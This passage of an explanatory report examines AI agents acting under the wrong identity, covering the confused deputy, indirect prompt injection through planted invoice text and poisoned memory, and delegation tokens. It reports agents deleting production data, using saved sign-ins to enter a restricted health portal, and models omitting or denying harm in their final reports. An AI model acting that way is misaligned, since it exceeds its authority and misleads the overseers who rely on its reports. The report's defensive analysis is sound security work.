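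Accounts of the cause differ. Experts who spoke to Reuters described the attack as prompt injection, the use of text to make a model depart from its instructions. In a letter to those affected, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta says the fault was in separate code that failed to check that the address in the request matched the one on file.

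Meta's version fits the confused deputy better and is probably closer to the truth. If the code accepted any address, the attackers had no need to deceive the model. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would have given them the accounts just as easily. Meta switched the assistant off and also removed the code that let it reset accounts. However, the company has a reason to say that its AI worked, and it is generous to say that a recovery tool functioned as intended when the system behind it would recover an account for the wrong person.

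Neither an account's owner nor an attacker has permission to edit the password record directly, so a table of permissions doesn't distinguish between them. The owner is entitled to a reset because they control the registered email address, but the code didn't check for that control.

A model's good judgement could not have replaced that check. The assistant might have suspected someone who asked to recover the Obama White House page with an unfamiliar address. But people do lose access to old email accounts, and when the account belongs to an ordinary user, an honest request may be worded exactly like a fraudulent one.

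### When a document makes the request

In all these cases somebody asked the deputy directly, but an agent can also receive a request from someone who has never contacted it. A language model works from a single text containing its developer's instructions, the user's task, and whatever the agent has read since, such as emails, web pages and tool output. Developers can label these parts, and they train models to prioritize some over others. But all of it reaches the model through the same input, and the model sometimes treats a sentence in a document as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

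In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's task involved only reading. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service has checked the caller's identity, but it has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

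On this view, prompt injection bypasses authorisation, and the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do when it reads the injected text, not on how clever the text is. The same text is harmless if the agent can only write summaries.

The stranger's text can take effect later. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and Surapani and colleagues cite research in which false entries in memory misled agents more easily than direct injection did. An agent may read a hostile email on Monday, save part of it as a note, and act on the note for a different user on Thursday, when the text looks like the agent's own conclusion.

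### Whether the old concept still fits

Surapani and colleagues see three differences between an agent and a deputy such as Hardy's compiler. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and vary from run to run. Authority is spread over users, operators, agents and services. And the hostile request arrives inside content rather than as an explicit call.

An agent's variability makes testing less informative. The compiler would have overwritten BILL every time, so a single test with that file name would have exposed the fault. An agent might ignore a planted instruction on most runs. If it obeys 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who sends fifty messages has a 78% chance that it obeys at least one (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). This is why Surapani and colleagues accept training and filters to reduce the number of successful attacks, but not as the only safeguard on a payment.

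When authority is spread across several agents, it is harder to tell on whose behalf a request is made. Tymshare's operating system at least had a record of both sources of the compiler's authority. A payment service at the end of a chain of agents usually receives only one credential, unless the agents pass along a token that also identifies the requester.

The hostile content is harder to fit into the definition because it is no longer clear who U is. Suppose the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices, not just summarise them, and text in one invoice changed the account number. If U is the user, Gallo's first condition fails because the user is allowed to make payments. Under the definition, there is then no confused deputy, even though the money went to a thief. The definition covers this case only if U is the thief, who has no account on the system and never sent the agent a request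 in the ordinary sense.

Gallo's rule about shrinking authority has the same gap. It would stop the payment in the original example, because a request to summarise invoices doesn't include the authority to pay them. But when the task is to pay invoices, the agent has that authority from the start, so the rule lets the altered payment through unless the original request specified the recipients.

The definition by Rajani and colleagues works better here because it depends on who influenced the result rather than who made the request. The thief determined where the money went and could not have sent it there directly, so the program fails their test. As in their copying program, the deputy uses the right authority for the right kind of task, but the attacker supplies the value.

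That also casts doubt on Surapani and colleagues' claim that the confused deputy "cannot arise" where programs hold only the references they were given. It can't arise in Hardy's form, but an agent with a capability to pay invoices can still pay the wrong account. Elsewhere they are more cautious, noting that a capability for a whole email service grants too much and that none of the agent frameworks they reviewed enforces capability discipline from end to end.

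Some defences they recommend resemble the tracking of values. The system labels everything the agent reads with its source and checks, outside the model, whether that source may prompt the proposed action. An agent that has read untrusted text loses its right to make changes until someone renews it. CaMeL, one of the systems they review, takes the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't add a step. Untrusted text might still supply a value for an existing step, so such a system also has to restrict which values may go where.

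These rules are awkward for an agent that runs unattended at night. In the clean-up example, the agent reads a queue of notes and then deletes volumes. If reading the notes suspends its right to delete, nobody is there to restore it. If the administrator exempts the queue, the colleague's note can again lead the agent to delete another team's volume. She could instead have the launcher get the list of volumes from the storage service, limit it to those unused for thirty days, and allow the notes only to take volumes off the list. A malicious note could then keep a volume that should have been deleted, which would cost a little money, but it could not add one to the list.

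Mark Miller remarked in the July thread that the attack, despite its name, has nothing to do with confusing the deputy. That was true of the compiler, which had no beliefs about whose file it was writing. The name fits better when an agent mistakes a line in an invoice for its user's instruction, because the agent is wrong about who is asking.

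## What surveys and incident collections show about deployed agents

Nobody knows how often deployed agents act under the wrong identity. Surveys and software scans give some idea of how common the conditions for it are, and incident collections describe some of the damage. People often quote figures from these two kinds of source as if they measured the same thing.

In the nightly clean-up, exposure begins on the day the developer leaves her production credential on the shared machine. The fault occurs on a night when the agent sends a request with that credential. Harm follows only if the request does damage, such as deleting a customer archive. Over many runs,

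P(harm from the fault) = P(exposure) × P(fault, if exposed) × P(harm, if the fault occurs).

For deployed agents, only exposure has a usable denominator, because researchers can count the organisations in a survey or the servers in a scan. For the other two, they would need the number of runs, which companies don't publish.

### Borrowed identities in the 2026 survey

The most detailed figures on exposure come from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on the Alliance's online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, a company that sells identity and access management for agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts. One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action.

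| Identity the agent acts under | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174% because many organisations use more than one arrangement. Borrowed identities are common among the respondents, with between 43% and 74% using human accounts, shared accounts or both. The lower figure applies if every organisation that uses human accounts also uses shared ones, and the higher if none uses both.

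It is less clear how far this applies to other organisations. With a random sample of 228, the figure for human accounts would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. But Baron describes no random sampling, and people who worry about agent identity may be more likely to fill in a survey about it. Also, 18% of respondents reported no use of agents. If the 31% is a share of all respondents, including these, the share among organisations that use agents could be as high as 38%.

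Baron also writes in a heading that most AI agents borrow an identity. The survey can't support this, because it counted organisations, not agents. A company with one experimental assistant on an employee's login and five hundred agents with their own identities would choose both answers. A human identity also isn't always the wrong one, since a company may have decided that a coding assistant should work under its user's account.

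In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 32% of respondents could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The headline is based on the other 68%, which includes any who could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly.

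In another survey by the Alliance, with the company Strata, 28% of respondents said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor "across all environments". Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. That goes too far, because a company that can trace actions everywhere except in one old system would also fall outside the 28%.

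Survey respondents can describe only the agents they know about. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments. Only 13% ran their agents fully autonomously, but 53% let them act alone on tasks they considered low-risk, which an administrator might well take to include a nightly clean-up of the staging environment.

### Missing controls in servers and frameworks

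Software scans don't depend on what survey respondents know. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis covers a known number of servers, but it counts each one equally, regardless of how many people use it. A static key also only makes it possible for an agent to act under the wrong identity, since the key may belong to the right principal.

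In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined what three multi-agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation specification provide before a developer adds anything. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model and checked whether tool calls outside the agent's task went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the specification.

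LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the paper's eight requirements by default. The paper's two comparisons give different results for MCP.

| Requirement | MCP in the comparison of frameworks | MCP in the comparison of standards |
|---|---|---|
| Each step of delegation traces back to a human grant | Partial | Partial |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | Absent | Absent |
| A credential works only for the program it was issued to | Partial | Partial |
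| Credentials are short-lived | Met | Met |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | Partial | Absent |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | Partial | Absent |
| A tamper-evident record covers every privileged action | Absent | Partial |
| Something outside the model decides what is allowed | Partial | Partial |

The first comparison rates what a system provides by default, and the second rates what a standard can provide, so a control that is partly present in the first shouldn't be absent from the second. Dantuluri and Sundi present the second as their own reading and invite readers to scrutinize individual cells. The comparisons disagree on three of the eight requirements, but the main gap remains because neither comparison shows MCP having any way to narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

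By default, none of the three frameworks prevented any of the four threats checked: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. MCP's defaults gave partial protection against a stolen token, because each token is tied to a particular server.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap. But their finding about the frameworks is credible, and they cite a separate audit that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. The finding is also modest, because none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. A company can build on LangGraph and put strict controls around it, and nobody has counted how many companies do this.

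### Damage without an attacker

Incident collections start with harm that somebody noticed and reported. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the security vendor Cyera, describe 188 cases in which AI systems harmed companies' production systems without an attacker. They began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and practitioners' reports. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They judged 344 cases relevant to companies, including the 188.

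The study classified cases by impact, with 59 under poor access control, bypassed guardrails and privilege escalation, 22 under exposure of data or secrets, and 137 under real-world damage. The total, 218, matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to two classes, but the study doesn't say so. Its text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, but its chart shows 69 and 10.

Halamish and Tokarev do not count the cases in which a credential or the wrong environment was decisive. The closest figure is their 59 access cases, which include agents that took on a developer's elevated privileges. But they also include an agent that was asked to close a user's cryptocurrency position and moved nearly all his balance from one of his own wallets to another. That agent exceeded its task, but nothing in the account suggests that it used the wrong identity. The PocketOS agent did use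 a credential nobody had given it for the task, but that case appears as an example of deletion. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 59.

The selection is also open to question because the sources, as Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge, favour public and dramatic events. They are more likely to include a deleted database, which may reach the newspapers, than a pull request that an agent opened under a colleague's name, which leaves little to report. An earlier version of the study also reported that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although its hosting company recovered the database. Cyera has an interest in reporting many cases, and the claim that five recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases is untested. I would trust the study as evidence that such damage happens without attackers, but I would not rely on any of its proportions.

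*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Ninety-two were failures without an adversary, and 87 of those harmed a real party. Kumar and colleagues state that their counts can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, and they disclose that their employer sells agent security. All 487 records list the access the agent's tools had as unknown, so the registry can't be used to determine how many of the agents held the wrong credential.

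*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorts 290 reports of agents misusing files into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, but 205 of the 290 came from GitHub issues, so a product with many users and a busy public issue tracker will tend to look worse.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting cases in which an agent acted in the wrong environment. Of its 199 incidents, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. The most common cause, a wrong target, accounted for 23 of the 72. This category covers the wrong environment, database, path, recipient, account, amount or unit.

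An agent can hit the wrong target under the right identity, for instance by sending too much money from the correct account. Other identity problems are counted under different causes. When coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts, the researchers labelled the cause "unchecked authority", as they did in 21 other cases. The labels are reasonably reliable, since a model that hadn't seen them assigned the same cause in 55 of the 72 incidents.

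The number of identity failures a study reports can depend heavily on how it defines them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorisation system, reviews eleven case studies from an experiment with live agents and classes seven as identity or authorisation failures. Its definition includes any case in which a message, a document or another agent led the agent to do something no authorised person had requested, so it covers most prompt injection, whichever credential the agent used.

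### Rates from rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues also report how often harm occurred across a known number of runs, which the other collections do not. They rebuilt incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause, and ran five current models on both versions. Across 108 such replications, the models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

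One replication directly tests an ambient credential. It is based on a case that Australia's government began investigating in September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent got into official health websites, including a portal for Medicare statistics. In the replication, the agent's browser held a saved sign-in. The models used it to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. In a longer series on what appears to be the same portal, one of the models, GPT-5.6-luna, caused the harm in 21 of 30 runs.

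These rates are for the middle factor in the formula, the chance of the fault if the agent is exposed. Suppose the true value for this portal is 70%. The fault would then occur in 0.07% of tasks if one task in a thousand brings an agent to such a page with a usable sign-in, and in 3.5% if one in twenty does. Nobody has measured how common such tasks are. Wang and colleagues also chose scenarios in which an agent had already gone wrong somewhere, so their average is weak evidence about an ordinary working day.

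### When the log names a person

Counting the fault in real deployments would require recognising it in the records. After a bad night in the clean-up example, the storage service's log might contain this entry, simplified and with invented details:

```
time:       2026-11-14 02:00:07
principal:  dana.reyes@example.com
action:     DeleteVolume
resource:   production/vol-7f3a
source:     10.0.4.17
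client:     python-sdk
result:     success
```

Dana Reyes is the developer who left her credential on the machine. The entry is accurate in that the service authenticated her credential, but she was asleep. It doesn't mention the agent, staging-cleaner, or the team that wrote the instruction. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) concludes that an action an agent takes with a person's credential looks the same in every downstream log as the person's own action. That is nearly right. The hour of this entry suggests that Reyes didn't act herself, but she might have scheduled a script on the same machine.

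This makes wrong-identity cases harder to count than other mistakes by agents. Roughly,

public cases = actual cases × P(noticed) × P(traced to an agent, if noticed) × P(published, if traced).

An incident collection can contain more cases of one fault than of another that happens equally often, if the first is easier to trace to an agent. As a made-up example, suppose people notice half of all cases of each fault and publish a tenth of those they trace to an agent. If the agent acts under its own name, investigators can trace nearly every case they notice, and about 5 in 100 become public. If it acts under a person's name and they trace only a fifth of the cases they notice, about 1 in 100 becomes public.

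People can also wrongly blame an agent for something a person did. Wang and colleagues found a headline attributing the deletion of a Swedish television series to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause. If Reyes had deleted the volumes herself, she could blame the agent, and the log entry wouldn't be enough to disprove her claim.

An investigator who suspects the agent has to look for evidence outside the service, such as the agent's transcript or the machine's process records, if anyone kept them. Even those may be incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that runtime records captured the program that carried out an action but not the chain of delegation above it. The agent's own account can't replace these records. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs,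 and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

When the agent and the service belong to different organisations, neither has all the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could see what the attacking agents did on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in the evaluation that was running the agents. OpenAI had the logs that connected the activity to a particular run. A log that kept both the agent's and the person's identity would make Reyes's case much easier to resolve, but the storage service can record only the information in the request.

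## Carrying the requester's identity along with the agent's

Only Dana Reyes appeared in the storage log because the request contained only her credential. A request's token can identify both the person and the agent. Before language-model agents were common, engineers designed a format for such tokens so that one web service could call another on a user's behalf.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard for such tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If an agent impersonates a user, the service cannot tell it apart from the user. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that the agent is acting for someone else. A token used for impersonation can still restrict what the agent may do and for how long, but the log will name the user rather than the agent. Neither term applies to an agent that acts only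 for itself, as staging-cleaner was meant to do.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

Suppose Charlie, an engineer, asks a pay assistant how much he earned in October. Under the standard, delegation takes four steps.

1. Charlie signs in, and the assistant's program receives a token that represents him, the subject token.
2. The program also holds a token that represents the agent, the actor token. It sends both to an authorisation server, a service that issues tokens, and specifies the service it wants to call and the scope it needs.
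3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Charlie. His token may contain a field, `may_act`, that identifies who is allowed to.
4. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, which the program sends to the pay service.

In simplified form, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "aud":   "https://pay.example.com",
  "sub":   "charlie@example.com",
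  "act":   { "sub": "pay-assistant" },
  "scope": "salary.read.self",
  "exp":   "10:05"
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the service it is for. `sub` is the person, `act` is the agent, and the last two fields set what the token allows and when it expires. The pay service can check the signature and each of these fields. It can apply separate rules to the person and the agent, such as one that bars agents from changing salaries, and it can log both names. It can't check what Charlie asked for, because his question isn't in the token.

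The actor token is optional. Without one, delegation is impossible, and the new token lets the agent impersonate Charlie. Even if the program sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties. So even when a product supports token exchange, the services an agent calls may not be able to tell that the agent is involved.

Cancelling Charlie's original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, because the standard creates no lasting link between them. Someone who wants to stop the agent may have to wait until its token expires, so short lifetimes are important.

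### Using the company's login provider

An agent often needs a service that belongs to another company, which runs its own authorisation server. The draft standard *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, known as ID-JAG (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), uses the identity provider as an intermediary. The identity provider is the service through which a company's staff sign in once to reach many applications.

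In the draft's example, a wiki needs a user's messages from a chat service. The user signs in to the wiki through the identity provider. The wiki sends the provider proof of this login and requests a grant for the chat service. If the administrator's policy permits it, the provider issues a signed grant, the ID-JAG. The wiki presents the grant to the chat service's authorisation server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.

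The user never sees a consent screen from the chat service because an administrator has already made that decision. This avoids the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about, but it also means the user is never asked about the particular access.

The grant in the example lasts five minutes, but that only limits how long the program has to redeem it. In another of the draft's examples, the resulting access token lasts 24 hours.

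An ID-JAG grant always identifies the user and the client, which is the program registered with the chat service, but it may not identify the agent. The actor field is optional, and the draft doesn't define how a provider should handle an actor token. If a company runs forty agents through one registered program, all forty have the same client identifier. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes stating the client, the authorising person and the actor separately in every token. *Agent Authenticator* also objects that ID-JAG depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the agent's key or the environment it runs in.

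The technology is still new. The May 2026 version of ID-JAG was a working-group document, valid until 22 November, and not a finished standard. The MCP community has built an extension on it, and in September the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* described that extension as stable. At that time Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, could accept ID-JAG grants only through an experimental feature that its developers advised against using in production, and its code for issuing them was still under review. Atlassian's support is in private beta, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes Okta's as early access. In July, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) proposed an event to test whether different companies' implementations work together.

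### Agent identities from cloud and identity companies

Google's agent identities give each agent its own principal, but a developer still has to decide when the agent should use it. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) decides this separately for each tool server on Google's agent platform. His agent uses a token to make one query on the employee's behalf, and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A backend program sends the emails after approval. Using the agent's own identity is simpler where every user may see the same data, but the service also needs the employee's identity where the answer should depend on who is asking.

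Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a summary of an AWS guide, describes how Amazon's agent platform can work with Okta, an identity services company. An administrator registers the agent with Okta and approves the applications it may reach. Okta then checks its policy each time the agent tries to act for someone. Amazon's platform exchanges the resulting ID-JAG for an access token that names both the user and the agent, and keeps the credentials away from the agent's code, as a credential broker does. These steps add about 0.6 seconds to a request that takes around 30 seconds.

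The guide also reports that after an administrator withdrew a user's access to the agent, Okta began refusing new requests in about one second, and existing tokens expired within five minutes. That is fast for staff accounts, but the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

Coding agents on laptops are harder to identify because they run under the developer's account. AWS recently extended trusted identity propagation, a feature that can copy details from a login token into CloudTrail, its activity log. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) uses this feature to record whether an engineer or an agent acted. Coding agents already mark the commands they start, for example with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, so an investigator could trace a missing storage bucket to a particular session.

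With such a record, the log would have shown at once that Reyes wasn't responsible. Steele reasons that agents generally aren't malicious and don't hide their presence. That is a fair assumption for accidents, but an environment variable is easy to lose. If the agent starts a command with an empty environment, the variable no longer distinguishes that command from one the engineer ran.

Agents that work for no particular user need a different arrangement. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton and colleagues, 2026), a draft by five authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity, proposes that the platform running an agent vouch for it to outside services. An administrator would configure each service once to trust the platform, instead of once for every agent. The November draft is exploratory, has no formal standing and doesn't represent the companies' plans.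 It excludes agents that act on behalf of a user, but is meant to work alongside delegation.

### Three sets of rights for a pay assistant

Naming both parties in a token doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do. The usual rule is that an action must be within the rights of the user, the rights of the agent, and the grant for the task. If U, A and T are these three sets, then

allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T.

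Suppose a company lets its pay assistant read salaries but not change them, so the assistant's permissions are A = {read own, read all}. Alice, who plans pay, may read everyone's salary, and Bob, the head of finance, may also change salaries.

| Person | Person's rights (U) | Task grant (T) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | read own | read own | read own |
| Charlie | read own | read all | nothing |
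| Alice | read own, read all | read own | read own |
| Bob | read own, read all, change pay | change pay | nothing |

Charlie's own rights don't allow the second request, and the agent's limits don't allow Bob's. Alice's case shows why the task grant is useful. She and the agent may both read every salary, but she asked only about her own payslip. If the agent opens a document containing a planted instruction to copy the whole payroll, the grant doesn't cover the copying.

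The rule prevents the standard confused deputy. But as with the password-reset service, U has to include what a person is entitled to have done for them as well as what they can do directly.

### Okta's comparison

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) reports a test of a similar assistant. Charlie, Alice and Bob had the rights shown in the table, but this time the agent could request all three rights. Each person made three requests through the agent. The first was to read their own pay, the second added reading everyone's pay, and the third added changing it.

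Okta set the agent up in two ways. In the first, the agent used a service app's identity, which is meant for ordinary software, and exchanged tokens to act for the user. In the second, it had its own identity and used ID-JAG. The agent received all nine tokens it requested in the first setup but only six in the second, where the server refused the three requests that went beyond the user's rights. These were Charlie's requests to read and to change other people's pay, and Alice's request to change pay. Bob, who had all three rights, got every token he requested in both setups.

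Okta sells the delegated version, which did better in the test, and attributes the difference to the identity model alone. But one of the tokens that let the agent read every salary names Charlie as its subject, so the server had his identity and evidently didn't limit the scope to his rights. The token-exchange standard allows a server to make that check. The test therefore shows the result of one configuration of Okta's product, not what token exchange always does.

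Without an actor field, that token lets the agent impersonate Charlie. This is an unusually bad case of impersonation because the token gives the agent rights in Charlie's name that he doesn't have himself. The pay service would log that Charlie had read the chief executive's salary.

The delegated version also depended on a check by the second server. When Charlie's agent asked to read all salaries, the identity provider issued an ID-JAG that included this scope. The second server refused the request when the agent tried to exchange the ID-JAG for an access token. If that server had accepted whatever the provider signed, the agent could have read all the salaries with a token that correctly named everyone involved.

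The decoded tokens that Okta published make the result credible. They also support the lesson that some server has to compare the requested scope with the user's rights, which is narrower than the lesson Okta draws. A separate agent identity makes it possible to limit and log the agent as well.

### Authority that passes through a sub-agent

The token format can record more than one agent. If the pay assistant hands a job to a payroll agent, the new token records the payroll agent as the current actor and the assistant in a second `act` field inside the first. The fields then show how the job passed from Bob to the payroll agent.

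Under the standard, however, a service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. Suppose Bob and the payroll agent may both change salaries, but the pay assistant may not. Bob asks the assistant for a summary, and the assistant passes the job to the payroll agent. The service checks only Bob's and the payroll agent's permissions, so it would allow a salary change even though the job came through the assistant. The authorisation server can prevent this by issuing a token with a narrower scope, but the standard doesn't require it to.

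Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the intersection to the whole chain instead. For agents with rights A₁, …, Aₙ, this gives

allowed = U ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ∩ T.

Each new agent can keep or shrink this set, but cannot enlarge it. Security researchers call this narrowing "attenuation". For Bob's summary, the assistant's limits would now apply to the payroll agent too.

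A service can apply this formula only if it can trust the record of the chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating that record from one exchange to the next. They propose six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. A company may well prefer not to show outsiders how its internal agents are organised, but a service can't apply the limits of an agent it doesn't know about.

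Macaroons take a different approach. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. The service that issues it has a secret key K and a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. From an identifier and the restrictions r₁ and r₂, it computes

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, r₁)

s₂ = H(s₁, r₂).

The token consists of the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the last value, here s₂. To add a third restriction, the holder computes H(s₂, r₃) and replaces s₂ with the result. To remove r₂, the holder would need s₁, which can't be computed from s₂. When the service receives the token, it repeats the calculation from K, compares the result with the value in the token and checks that every restriction is satisfied.

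The pay assistant could thus take a macaroon for reading salaries, add the restrictions "sales department only" and "until 10:15", and give the result to a sub-agent. It wouldn't have to contact an authorisation server, so narrowing a token for one small job adds almost no overhead.

Attenuation depends on separating the agents as well as their tokens. The sub-agent can't turn its own macaroon into the assistant's wider one. But if both agents run under one user account and the assistant keeps its macaroon in an environment variable, the sub-agent may be able to read that macaroon there, as the tests by Li and colleagues suggest.

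*Agent Authenticator* addresses this weakness by keeping the keys in secure hardware, outside the agent's reach. A person signs a mandate that lists the services, actions and time allowed. An agent can delegate only a subset of its mandate, and only if the mandate permits delegation. The design hasn't been fully built, and *Agent Authenticator* acknowledges that an attacker who misleads an agent can still misuse the services its mandate covers.

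### When both identities are correct

The intersection rule gives little protection when the user already holds the dangerous right. Okta compares the PocketOS deletion to the failure in its own test, and argues that an agent bound to its user can reach only what the user can. But the user, Jer Crane, founded the company and could presumably delete its production database, so binding the agent to his rights would not have prevented the deletion. Preventing it would have required a limit on the agent itself or on its task, such as access to staging only.

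Reyes is in the same position, because her job sometimes requires deleting production volumes. Many coding agents have no rights separate from the developer's, so A equals U. Any further restriction then has to come from T, which somebody has to write. If the agent chooses the scope of its own token, how narrow T is depends on the model's judgement.

Delegation also has no effect on requests that don't use it. If the nightly agent finds Reyes's old key and the storage service still accepts such keys, the agent can use the key without an authorisation server comparing anybody's rights. This is common, since few of the MCP servers in the analysis cited earlier used OAuth.

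Other services accept the new token but ignore the actor field. Such a service treats a request from Charlie's agent as one from Charlie, so it handles as impersonation a token that the authorisation server issued for delegation. McGuinness notes that services have no consistent way to signal that they support the field, so the authorisation server may lack this information.

It is safer for the authorisation server to narrow the scope to what Charlie, the agent and the task all permit before it issues the token. The service then enforces that scope even if it ignores the agent, and only the log is wrong. If the authorisation server instead leaves the agent's limits to the service, a service that ignores the agent will not enforce them.

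When an agent runs unattended, the user isn't there to sign in. ID-JAG lets an identity provider accept a refresh token, a longer-lived credential from an earlier login, in place of a new login. McGuinness's *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) proposes a short-lived token for requests that move from one service to another after the user has left. With either method, a token issued at two in the morning could correctly name the administrator and the agent and show that she had signed in earlier, but it wouldn't show that she wanted that night's deletions.

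### Whether identity can establish intent

Critics extend this point to identity in general. Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may take that action for that person or task. Tallam argues that existing authorisation systems don't account for intent, because they check each request separately. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email outside the company, even though nobody meant to let it do one after the other.

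*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) states the argument formally. The same agent can present the same key and token in two requests, and one may be authorised while the other isn't, because the requests have different origins. Suppose the company lets the assistant change salaries on Bob's behalf. At 10:00 he orders a rise for one employee, and the assistant gets a token that lasts an hour. At 10:20 he asks for a summary of pay by department, and a line planted in a spreadsheet leads the assistant to raise somebody else's salary. The user, agent and token are the same for both changes, so a rule based only on those three has to allow both or neither.

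A separate token for each task would deal with this example, provided the assistant no longer had the first token when it started the summary. It would not help if the planted text changed the 3% rise in the original task to 30%. ID-JAG allows more detailed grants than a list of scopes, so a company could in principle include the employee's name and the largest permitted rise. The pay service would have to check these details, and something other than the model would have to take them from Bob's request before the agent read anything untrusted.

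Defenders of identity checks can reply that the checks don't depend on intent. In Okta's test, the server refused Charlie's agent because Charlie lacked permission. It would have done the same whether he was curious, a document had misled the agent, or the model had misread his request. A check on a request's purpose would have to recognise a bad purpose, which an agent may describe as a good one.

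This reply is convincing but limited, and Tallam's proposal also relies on identity. The proposal checks an agent's plan against the whole delegation chain and the session's history, so it could forbid outside email once the agent has read a confidential file. The core software behaved as designed in Tallam's trials, but the full system has not yet been tested with live agents. Someone also has to identify in advance each combination of actions to forbid.

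The IT Nerd's *FusionAuth 1.70 Lets Companies Securely Open Their Apps to Customers’ AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity product that lets a service attach an optional statement of intent when it exchanges a token. FusionAuth keeps the statement for audit and suggests that developers review these records during testing to find out which permissions an agent needs. This is a sensible use, but the statement would be a weak basis for allowing an action if it came from the agent, because an agent that mistook a thief's account number for a supplier's would still report that it was paying an invoice.

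The purpose of the nightly clean-up is easier to put into a grant because it is the same every night. The administrator can write a single grant that allows only deletions in staging, and the storage service can enforce it without information about why the agent is deleting a volume. She could also restrict the grant to volumes unused for thirty days, but only if the service, rather than the agent, checks how long each volume has been idle.

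## Fixing the identity before the agent starts

A narrow grant for staging-cleaner has no effect if the agent's script finds and uses Reyes's key instead. Whoever sets up the job can prevent this before two o'clock by choosing which credential the software will use and making sure it has no access to any others.

### One credential source or an error

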